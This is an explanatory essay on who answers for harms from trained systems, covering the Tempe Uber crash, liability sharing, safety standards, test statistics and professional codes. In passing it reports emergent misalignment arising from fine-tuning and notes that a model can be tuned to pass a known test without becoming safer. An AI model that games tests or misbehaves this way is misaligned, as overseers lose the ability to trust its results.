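The problem of many hands already existed within a single company, where separate groups write separate modules and nobody makes all the decisions. The program may also depend on other companies' software and on hardware with its own faults. Training adds more people, from those who collect the data to those who monitor the model after release. A company can also start from a model trained by another firm, which is itself the work of many people. Cooper and colleagues say that tracing harm through such a chain is a technical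 challenge that people can meet. Research on emergent misalignment is unsettled, but it suggests that this view is optimistic for large models.

Programmers have often described bugs as a natural hazard of software, so that nobody has to answer for them. Cooper and colleagues think this excuse has become more plausible, because a trained classifier is expected to make some errors. If one scored 100%, developers would suspect that it had memorised its examples. In Cooper and colleagues' hypothetical example, a skin cancer detector that is 94% accurate would make about 600 mistakes among 10,000 patients, and the developer could describe every one as expected. But what counts as unavoidable changes over time, because better tools for finding an error can make it careless to leave it in.

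The same detector illustrates the third barrier. Nissenbaum compares blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since the bullet helps cause the death but intends nothing. A developer who says that the detector performed within its guaranteed margin of error is treating 6% as a property of the machine, when people decided that 6% was good enough. Chance can also be a scapegoat. Changing only the order of the training examples can noticeably change how well a tumour detector works, so a missed tumour may look like bad luck even though somebody chose how many versions to train and which one to release.

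AECL at first trusted its software so much that it blamed a switch in Hamilton and suggested an electrical fault in Tyler. Some later accounts made the computer the scapegoat by blaming the deaths on a software error alone.

Ownership without liability means that companies claim strong rights over their software while using licence terms to avoid paying for the harm it does. AECL claimed proprietary rights over the Therac-25's design. Cooper and colleagues write that companies now cite trade secrets to keep independent auditors away from their models. Some companies also blame users for misusing a product whose proper use was never clear, and the paper gives Tesla's Autopilot as an example. Secrecy is more damaging when software is learned, because an outsider needs the training data and records of development choices, as well as the finished program, to audit it.

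None of the four barriers to accountability is permanent. Cooper and colleagues point out that most computer scientists traced discrimination by trained systems to biased data and developed ways to correct for it, when they could have dismissed it as a bug or an inherent limitation. These methods do not always work, but a developer can no longer easily claim that nothing could be done.

### What each contributor can know and change

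A chatbot that gives dangerous advice may have been shaped by six groups of people, each with different information and powers. This breakdown divides the work more finely than Hilbert's layers of intention do.

| Contributor | Can know | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Where the material came from and what it leaves out | Coverage, labels and documentation |
| Rater | The guidelines and the answers being compared | Individual ratings, and whether to query a bad guideline |
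| Base-model developer | The training data, the objective and the test results, but only some of the later uses | The parameters that every later user receives |
| Fine-tuner | Its own examples and tests, but rarely the original data | The parameters of its own version |
| Deployer | The setting, the users and their complaints | System prompt, filters, human checks, and whether to switch the system off |
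| User | The purpose of the question, and sometimes whether the answer makes sense | The prompt, and whether to act on the answer |

The people best placed to notice a problem often cannot fix it. A deployer hears the complaints but may have no access to the parameters, much as the staff in Yakima saw the burns but could not inspect AECL's code. When ChatGPT began mentioning goblins, OpenAI had designed the reward, trained the model and deployed it, so the company could compare the outputs with the training records. If three companies had done those jobs, the one receiving the complaints would have had to persuade the other two to investigate.

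A fine-tuner can also combine two things that looked harmless separately. In emergent misalignment, these may be the fine-tuner's insecure code and the stories about villains in the original developer's web text. Each company has part of the information needed to foresee the result, so it is reasonable to expect the developer to publish what it knows about fine-tuning and the fine-tuner to test the model on subjects outside its own trade. Cooper and colleagues likewise say that a developer may share the blame for a bad use if it does not make clear what its model is for.

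Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, argues that a trained model makes the problem of many hands worse by combining many people's contributions in a single object. In most institutions, several people handle an important decision, and one may catch another's mistake. By contrast, a skewed guideline for raters can affect every copy of a model at once. Singhal compares training to building a speed bump, which keeps slowing drivers after the engineer has gone home, but acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect because training can also produce behaviour that none of the contributors expected.

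Singhal thinks that laws should trace responsibility further back than the EU's AI Act, which gives duties to the providers and deployers of high-risk systems but does not follow a model's judgement back to everyone who helped to form it. Holding all of those people responsible would mean including the millions who wrote the web pages it was trained on, but Thompson's two questions narrow the list. Someone who posted a story about a villain may have contributed to a model's misbehaviour without knowing that the model existed. A rater who followed a bad guideline has a better excuse than the manager who wrote it. Singhal similarly argues that people should answer according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene.

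A company can decide who is accountable for a system before anything goes wrong. *Responsibility and Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* argues that organisations often have good moral reasons to write accountability into their internal rules. A developer could make one manager answerable for a dataset and require them to explain its gaps, whether or not they would deserve blame for a later accident. Cooper and colleagues recommend audits at each stage of development. These would give the manager findings to explain and show the next team what it was receiving.

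### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first time a self-driving car had killed a pedestrian. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, and an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

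The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives these classifications and predictions for Herzberg:

| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
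| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Stationary or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

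The system detected Herzberg in plenty of time but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded the record of where she had been, so although she was walking steadily across the road, it kept treating her as a new object with no history of movement. Uber had also not programmed the system to expect pedestrians to cross outside marked crossings, although its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and its operators had occasionally met people doing so.

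The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. The car was travelling at about 43 mph (19.3 m/s), and Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², so it needed nearly 27 metres to stop. Herzberg was only about 22 metres away. Uber had programmed the system to hold off braking for one second, to allow for false alarms and give the operator time to act. After that second, it would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent a collision, not merely make one less severe. Because it could no longer prevent this one, it began to slow gently and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. The car was doing 39 mph shortly before it hit her.

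The Volvo's own emergency braking might have helped, but Uber had switched it off because the radars might interfere with each other. A British research centre later recreated the crash with a standard XC90 and a moving dummy. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

The shifting classifications are the sort of error one expects from a trained system, and nobody at Uber chose them. But people did choose to discard an object's history when its classification changed, delay the braking and switch off Volvo's braking system. They could have chosen differently even with an imperfect classifier. After the crash, Uber kept that history, allowed for people crossing the road anywhere, and changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's braking system could stay on.

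Vasquez was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. It gave Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

The agency also listed contributing factors, including Uber's poor assessment of risks, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with automation complacency, which is people's tendency to stop paying attention to a system that rarely fails. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the videos. The NTSB also listed Herzberg's crossing the road outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient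 oversight of testing.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, as BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023) and Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reported. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, which had quickly settled with Herzberg's family.

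### Was the operator a moral crumple zone?

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because blaming the person protects the system's reputation.

The Tempe crash fits in some respects. Vasquez was the only person convicted of a crime, although the NTSB identified several decisions by Uber that had made the crash more likely. Uber relied on her to monitor the automation for failures. The NTSB found that people are very poor at this and tend to get worse as failures become rarer. The system gave her no warning when it detected the emergency, and its eventual alert came too late to be useful.

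Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. It would not be reasonable for someone relying on the alert. But Vasquez's job was to watch the road throughout, and doing so would have given her more than an instant to respond. She could also have overridden the system at once with the brake pedal or steering wheel. She therefore had more control than the person Elish describes, and some blame was fair.

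The case would be clearer if Vasquez had been using the tablet that Uber installed for operators to record unusual events. She told investigators that she had been, but the tablet's data did not support this. With only one operator in the car, Uber's procedures sometimes required that person to look away from the road. An operator who missed a pedestrian while following those procedures would have had a strong excuse, and blaming the operator alone would have been seriously unjust.

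Blaming Vasquez did not fully protect Uber either. Arizona suspended the company's testing, the NTSB criticised its safety culture in detail, and Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020. The term "moral crumple zone" best describes the criminal punishment in this case, which fell on one person although the causes were spread across an organisation. Using the term does not imply that Vasquez did nothing wrong.

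Singhal reverses Elish's idea and argues that the machine can be the crumple zone. When people say that a model "went rogue", they blame the model and overlook the people who trained and deployed it. In Tempe, the software did fail to recognise a pedestrian and the operator was watching television, but an explanation that mentioned only one of these facts would leave out the people who removed the other protections.

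### Dividing the damages

Blaming one party for a harm does not reduce the blame another deserves. A court or the public can fully blame both Vasquez for her inattention and Uber for its poor supervision. Damages, however, have to add up to the victim's loss, because the victim should be compensated for it only once.

Suppose a trained system causes a loss of $10 million, and a court finds the company that fine-tuned it 50% responsible, the deployer 30% and the data supplier 20%. Under several liability, each owes the victim only its own share: $5 million, $3 million and $2 million. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full $10 million from any one of them. If the deployer pays it all, it can then claim $5 million from the fine-tuner and $2 million from the data supplier. If all three can pay, each ends up paying the same amount as under several liability.

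The difference appears when the fine-tuner is insolvent. In the table's scenario, the fine-tuner pays nothing and, under joint and several liability, the victim collects the full sum from the deployer. Some legal systems then divide the fine-tuner's unpaid share among the solvent parties in proportion to their responsibility, which here is 30 to 20.

| Rule | Deployer finally pays | Data supplier finally pays | Victim goes without |
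|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $3 million | $2 million | $5 million |
| Joint and several liability | $8 million | $2 million | Nothing |
| Joint and several, with the missing share divided | $6 million | $4 million | Nothing |

Joint and several liability can be harsh on a contributor with a small share. If the deployer were insolvent too, the data supplier might have to pay the whole $10 million despite having only 20% of the responsibility. A small supplier might reasonably decide the business was not worth the risk. US states differ over which rule to use, and some apply joint and several liability only to defendants whose share is above a certain level.

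Several liability makes the victim bear the risk that a company will run out of money. The deployer could have checked the fine-tuner's finances or required it to carry insurance before using its model. The victim usually had no say in which companies worked together and may never have heard of the fine-tuner. So joint and several liability seems the better rule for companies that chose to do business with each other. It is harder to justify for someone who published a free dataset and never dealt with the deployer.

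A missing company can cause the same problem as an insolvent one. If a model's developer is anonymous or the victim cannot sue it, the other defendants have a reason to assign that developer as large a share of the responsibility as possible. Where several liability allows a court to count an absent party's share, the victim loses that part of the compensation unless insurance or a compensation fund covers it.

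The percentages are also less exact than they look. In the Tempe crash, no experiment could show how much responsibility belonged to the missing second operator and how much to the one-second delay, since either might have been decisive. Under several liability, a court has to settle such questions before it knows how much each defendant owes the victim. Joint and several liability lets the victim collect first and leaves the companies to argue over their shares afterwards. This is sensible because the companies have the contracts and development records.

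Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for a range of harms that many people contribute to, and would make those best placed to prevent the harm pay for it. Victims would not have to prove which contributor was careless. A court would still have to decide who was best placed, which depends on the defect. In Tempe it was Uber, which could change the software, restore Volvo's automatic braking and put a second person in the car. For a flaw in a base model that hundreds of companies have adapted, it may be the original developer, if somebody tells the developer about the injuries.

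## Why do software safety standards fit trained systems badly?

After the Therac-25 and Tempe accidents, investigators worked out what the companies should have checked before anyone was hurt. Safety standards aim to settle this in advance by listing the work a manufacturer must do before release and the records it must keep. A court may treat the standards as evidence of what reasonable care requires.

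Three standards cover much of the software written by programmers that could kill someone if it failed. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic systems, such as those that shut down a chemical plant in an emergency. ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles, and DO-178C covers software on aircraft.

### How the standards work for written code

The three standards differ in detail but require much the same sequence of work. For the braking rule, it would go roughly like this:

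1. Engineers list the hazards, such as a car that fails to brake for a pedestrian, and grade each one. Under ISO 26262, the grade depends on severity, exposure and controllability, as Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?* explains. Controllability means how easily the driver or others could still avoid the harm.
2. They write requirements, which start out general ("stop before reaching a pedestrian") and become detailed enough to program ("brake if the gap is less than v²/2a").
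3. Programmers write the code, and other people review it.
4. Testers run tests based on the requirements, then measure how much of the code those tests executed.

Traceability connects these steps with a documented link from each requirement to the code that implements it and the test that checks it. If the car later hits someone on a wet road, an investigator can follow the links from the number 8 to the requirement behind it and the people who approved it.

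More dangerous software needs more checking. DO-178C has five levels, based on the worst effect a software fault could have on the aircraft. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) sets out how much of the code the tests must exercise at each level. It covers the previous edition, DO-178B, but these rules have not changed.

| Level | Worst effect of a fault | What the tests must exercise |
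|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Every condition, shown to affect the result by itself |
| B | Hazardous | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major | Every statement |
| D | Minor | Every general requirement, with no measure of code coverage |
| E | None | Nothing |

Each level from C upwards also requires the coverage set for the level below. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. Suppose one line of code makes the car brake if a pedestrian is too close or the driver presses the pedal.

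| Test | Pedestrian too close | Pedal pressed | Car should brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 produce both outcomes of the decision, which is enough for level B. But the car would pass both even if the programmer had forgotten the pedal. MC/DC also requires test 3, which shows that the pedal can change the result by itself. A decision with n conditions generally needs at least n + 1 tests, or 11 for ten conditions, while trying every combination would take 1,024. ISO 26262 recommends MC/DC most strongly for its top grade. NASA lists this recommendation among comparable rules in other industries.

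Tests based on requirements can show that a program does what it should, but they can easily miss anything extra it does. Hayhurst and colleagues explain that coverage helps find such unintended functions. If the tests never reach some code, the engineers have to find out whether a test or a requirement is missing, or whether the code should not be there. ChatGPT's goblins were an unintended function in this sense, but there was no unexecuted line of code that could have revealed them.

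According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no commercial aircraft crash on record has been attributed to a failure of software certified under DO-178. This record is impressive, but certified software can still contribute to a crash. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to one faulty sensor. The software met its requirements, but the requirements were dangerous. In *Explicate ’78*, a study for the US aviation regulator, Holloway and Graydon (2018) point out that DO-178C relies on a separate process to assess safety and supply sound requirements. The standard is a good method for making code match its requirements, but it depends on someone being able to write those requirements first.

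### Full coverage of a small network

A tiny pedestrian detector shows how little code coverage reveals about learned behaviour. It receives two numbers between 0 and 1: u, for how upright a shape is, and c, for how strongly it contrasts with the background. Training has produced these formulas:

h₁ = max(0, 2u − 1)

h₂ = max(0, 1 − 2c)

score = h₁ − h₂

The car brakes if the score is above 0.5.

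| Scene | u | c | h₁ | h₂ | Score | Brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in a pale coat | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Patch of dark road | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 | No |
| Pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | No |

The program makes three decisions: whether each of the two hidden values is above zero, and whether the score is above 0.5. Across the first two scenes, each decision comes out both true and false. Because each decision has only one condition, these two tests achieve full MC/DC. The car passes both tests but then fails to brake for the pedestrian in the dark coat.

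If more training halves the weight on h₂, the score becomes h₁ − 0.5h₂. The scene with the dark coat then scores 0.7 and the car brakes. The first two scenes still give the same braking decisions and cover all the code, so the coverage report is identical for the network that misses the pedestrian and the one that detects her. The two networks differ only in a parameter, which a coverage tool treats as data.

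Testers could instead record which hidden values are above zero. The two tests produce two of the four possible patterns, and the dark coat produces a third. But a coat with a contrast of 0.4 produces the same pattern as the dark coat and scores 0.8 in the original network, so one test of that pattern might miss the problem. A network with 1,000 such values has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns, roughly a 1 followed by 301 zeros.

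Algebra can do better than testing here. The original score for a fully upright shape is above 0.5 whenever c is above 0.25, which proves that the car brakes for all such shapes. Researchers have proved comparable properties for networks designed for ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes work on ACAS Xu as the most developed research on certifying aviation AI within stated assumptions. The inputs to ACAS Xu are quantities such as distance, angle and speed, so an engineer can write down what should happen when another aircraft is close. An engineer can't do the same for a pedestrian seen by a camera, because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

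### Why "detect pedestrians" cannot become a list of code requirements

Engineers can divide the braking requirement into measuring the speed, calculating the stopping distance and comparing it with the gap. Each part is specific enough to program and test. They can't divide "detect pedestrians" this way. A requirement to find upright shapes with two legs would exclude a wheelchair user, someone bending to tie a shoelace, and a child half hidden by a parked car. It might also exclude Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle. If engineers add "or a person in a wheelchair", they still have to define a wheelchair.

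A developer can still write requirements for the data and the results. It might require 2,000 night-time images of wheelchair users in the test set and a miss rate below 1% on them. An auditor can count the images, check the labels and repeat the test. These records matter for accountability because they show whether anyone considered wheelchair users. But the auditor can't trace the requirement into the trained model, because nobody can identify the parameters that implement it or confirm by inspection that those parameters do nothing undesirable in other situations.

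Standards bodies recognise the problem. The software part of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at all but the lowest of its four safety levels. In 2021, SAE International took the first step towards an aviation standard for trained systems by publishing *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, which it describes as an analysis of how and why existing standards cannot be reliably used for AI.

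### What the newer documents require

Several documents now address the gap, and their status varies widely. Most supplement the older standards, which still apply to the surrounding code and hardware.

| Document | Field | What it adds | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Road vehicles | A search for hazards that arise without a malfunction | Full standard since 2022 |
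| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | All industries | A way to classify AI by how well existing methods suit it | Technical report from 2024, with no binding requirements |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Road vehicles | Safety requirements, data controls and an assurance argument for AI components | Provisional specification from December 2024 |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous vehicles and similar products | A safety case for the whole product | Voluntary US standard since 2020 |
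| AMLAS | All industries | A six-stage safety argument for a trained component | Free guidance from the University of York, 2021 |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Aviation | A development process for trained components | Draft |

ISO 26262 concerns malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. But when the detector gives a pedestrian a score of 0.31, every chip and line of code may be working as designed. ISO 21448 covers hazards of this kind. Engineers using it look for conditions that expose the weakness, such as low sun or dark clothing, and sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They can address known hazards by improving the system or restricting where it drives, and use varied testing to look for unknown ones. Uber's operators had met people crossing outside marked crossings before the Tempe crash, so the situation was known and the company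 could have designed for it.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 helps developers decide whether to use AI in a safety function, and it sorts the technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I, and Class II needs extra methods that engineers can identify. For Class III, nobody knows a sufficient set of methods. The two-value network above could plausibly be Class I, because anyone can analyse it completely. A camera-based detector would need at least the extra methods of Class II. ISO and IEC have been working on a successor, TS 22440, which would contain requirements.

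AMLAS gives the most detailed account of what to do with a trained component. For a pedestrian detector, its six stages would be:

1. Define where the car will drive and what its safety depends on the detector doing.
2. Turn this into requirements for the model, such as a maximum miss rate at 50 metres in rain.
3. Collect data that represents those conditions, and justify any gaps.
4. Train the model, and record why the team chose its design and settings.
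5. Test the model on data that the training team did not use.
6. Install it in the car, and check that it still works with the real camera and computer.

At each stage the developer writes down a claim, the evidence for it and the reasoning that connects them. Together these form part of a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. ISO/PAS 8800 requires a similar argument for AI in road vehicles. UL 4600 extends it to the whole product, including maintenance, people outside the vehicle and what happens when a sensor fails. Much of UL 4600 is a list of topics that the safety case must address, and the developer must track measurements after release that could prove its claims wrong. UL 4600 does not set a maximum crash rate or miss rate.

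Aviation is moving more slowly. The draft standard ARP6983/ED-324 has a W-shaped process made of two Vs. According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), the first V covers design and validation, and the second implementation and verification on the hardware that will fly. Regulators are expected to accept the standard as a way to comply with their rules.

SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, set up a joint committee in 2019. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited public comments in August 2025. Committee slides from the same month, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists the target as 31 December 2026. An analysis of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027, so the finished standard will not yet cover reinforcement learning.

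These documents link requirements to data, tests and arguments, because none of them can restore the link from a requirement to a readable rule. The developer usually decides how much evidence is enough. Management standards, which cover a company's procedures for AI in general, do not specify how much is enough either, and the EU's AI Act relies on separate European standards for much of its detail.

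### Changing a model after approval

With written code, traceability helps engineers find which tests a change affects. Retraining a network can change any of its outputs, so in principle each new version needs to be fully retested.

In the United States, the FDA lets medical-device companies agree on changes with it in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Congress authorised these plans in 2022, and the FDA issued its final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. A plan describes the intended changes, sets out a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan together with the device, the company can make those changes without applying again. Other significant changes still need a new application.

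For example, the plan for a program that flags possible strokes on brain scans might allow retraining on scans from new hospitals. Each new version would have to find at least as many strokes in every age group, without more false alarms, on a test set that the training team has never seen. The company commits to these requirements before it sees the results, so it cannot relax them to pass a weaker model. The FDA can later check whether the company followed the plan.

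This works best for narrow devices whose important errors people can list. Emergent misalignment shows the risk with broader models, since a plan that tested only the code would have missed it.

### How much testing would be enough?

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian with probability p in each scene, and a tester tries n independent scenes without a miss. The probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still reasonably consistent with it, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

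(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If the detector misses nobody in 300 scenes, the tester can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 scenes without a miss.

The test scenes must be independent and resemble those the car will encounter. A camera recording 30 frames a second produces 3,000 frames in 100 seconds, but they may all show the same few people on the same street. Three thousand sunny scenes would reveal little about how the model performs in rain. The model must also stay the same throughout the test.

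*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this calculation to driverless cars. US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, they would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. Reported injuries were far more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so just under 4 million miles without an injury would show the same for injuries.

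These distances assume a perfect record. With one death, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that if the cars' death rate were the same as human drivers', estimating it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving, with 96 expected deaths. They concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release.

Standards for written code avoid this problem by not relying on statistics. Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, and no one could fly the three billion failure-free hours needed to demonstrate that. Hayhurst and colleagues write that the industry relies on structural coverage partly because the usual statistical approaches to quality, which work well for physical devices, do not apply to software. Coverage reveals little about a trained system,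 and the statistics are still too weak for the rarest failures. *Bounding the Black Box* proposes statistical certification for AI. This is sensible for errors common enough to measure, but it cannot avoid the 3/n limit without further assumptions.

### What the driverless mileage shows

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, reports driving 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with an estimate for human drivers in the same areas.

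| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The result for serious crashes is strong despite the small numbers. The published figures imply that Waymo had about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. If Waymo's true average were more than nine, a count of only three would be rare. So if the benchmark is right, the real reduction is very likely to be at least 84%. Waymo also had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93.

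At the 2013 national rate, one would expect about three deaths in 271.3 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would only just support the claim that Waymo is no worse than average. The record includes at least one death if one counts crashes regardless of fault. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths, and it does not report them separately.

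The comparison is also limited because it excludes motorways, its human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Waymo chose the method. However, Waymo publishes the data and bases its count on crash reports that it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles, and its researchers judged for themselves which crashes were serious enough to report to the police. The institute published the result as *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*.

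A more basic problem is that Waymo counts all its software and hardware releases together in the 271.3 million miles, because separating them would weaken the statistics. The total is good evidence about the company's overall process, but a version released yesterday has almost no miles of its own. Waymo acknowledges this distinction, and uses tests and a safety case to decide whether each release is ready. It treats the crash record as a later check on those decisions.

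A good average can also hide a specific fault. Waymo cars in Atlanta and Austin drove past stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing and stop arms out. The company recalled its software in December 2025 and reported no collisions. A low injury rate does not, however, excuse passing a school bus while children may be crossing. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the repair had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo gave for full installation of the corrected software. The fault could lie in a trained component, a written rule or the way they interact.

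### Who checks the safety case?

Critics object that a safety case lets developers assess their own work. The developer chooses the claims, the tests, the pass criteria and the argument that connects them, and has a commercial interest in concluding that the product is ready. DO-178C at least requires a company to meet objectives that somebody else wrote.

The contrast with older standards is smaller than it seems. Manufacturers have always produced most of the evidence for certification, and the US aviation regulator delegated much of the work on the 737 MAX to Boeing. Holloway and Graydon also found it hard to identify why, according to DO-178C, meeting its objectives should make software acceptable, and had to reconstruct the argument themselves. A safety case states that argument in writing, so outsiders can challenge it.

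UL 4600 requires independent assessment, and ISO 26262 requires greater independence for more dangerous functions. Under ISO 26262, an assessor can work for the company that makes the product if they do not answer to the managers responsible for releasing it. Such a person may know the system better than an outsider would, but their career still depends on the company.

Hiring an outside firm is not enough either. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had written the aircraft's safety case, with a separate company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser. In his official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had missed the danger and had become a paperwork exercise, because people assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway. A developer with millions of crash-free miles could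 easily make the same assumption about its next model.

The usual definition of a safety case calls for an argument that is "compelling, comprehensible and valid". Holloway and Graydon leave those words out of their definition because a bad safety case is still a safety case. To judge whether the safety case for a trained system is good, an assessor needs access to the training data, the failed tests and the model itself. Ideally, the assessor would also run tests that the developer has not seen, since a developer can tune a model to pass a known test without making it safer.

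The assessor also needs the power to delay a release. The FDA has this power over medical devices, and it reviews a company's change control plan before the company uses it. But US carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA normally acts only after a problem appears on the road, as it did with the school buses.

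## What do engineers and their employers answer for?

Where no regulator has to approve a release, as with American cars, someone inside the company decides whether the product is ready. That person's duties may come from a profession, the employer's procedures, or the company's promises to the public. Software engineers have few professional duties compared with doctors, lawyers or bridge engineers.

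### Professional codes

In 1999 two professional bodies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, adopted a joint *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice*. Under the code, engineers should accept full responsibility for their own work, approve software only if they have "a well-founded belief that it is safe, meets specifications, passes appropriate tests", and tell the appropriate people about any danger they believe it poses. Managers must not ask an engineer to breach the code, nor punish one for raising ethical concerns.

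An engineer can apply this test to the braking rule v²/2a fairly easily. For a trained pedestrian detector, the specification is vague and the tests cover only a sample of scenes, so a great deal depends on whether the engineer's belief is well founded. An engineer who approved the detector for night driving, knowing that the footage contained hardly any night scenes, would have trouble showing that their belief was well founded.

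The ACM's general code, revised in 2018, calls for "extraordinary care" in identifying and reducing the risks of machine learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, the code says the system should not be deployed without "frequent reassessment of risk as the system evolves in use". Matthias, by contrast, treated such unpredictability as a reason to excuse the manufacturer.

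The ACM can expel a member who breaks its code of ethics, but programmers don't need to be members to work. There is also some evidence that the code has little effect on people's decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, gave 63 students and 105 professional developers short workplace dilemmas. Asking some of them to consider the code made no observable difference to their answers. The dilemmas were hypothetical, so the study could not show whether a code helps an engineer who already wants to refuse an instruction and needs something to cite.

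### Licensing and malpractice

In the United States, a licensed professional engineer puts a personal seal on the plans for a bridge, and a state board can take the licence away. The national council that runs the licensing exams added one for software engineering in 2013. Only 81 people took it in five sittings, and the council dropped it after April 2019. Few software engineers needed the licence, because most states exempt people who work on their employer's products. The ACM had opposed licensing since 1999, arguing that it was premature and would not make software more reliable.

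Unlicensed engineers can still go to prison for crimes they knowingly commit. In 2017 a US court sentenced James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer, to 40 months for his part in developing software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test was running. The software's makers wanted it to do this. Prosecutors would find it much harder to show that an engineer knew about behaviour that came from training and that nobody had asked for.

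Civil claims do not require such knowledge. Courts judge an ordinary negligence claim by what a reasonable person would have done, and a malpractice claim by what competent members of the profession customarily do. American courts have mostly refused to treat programmers as professionals in this sense, often because programming requires no licence or prescribed training.

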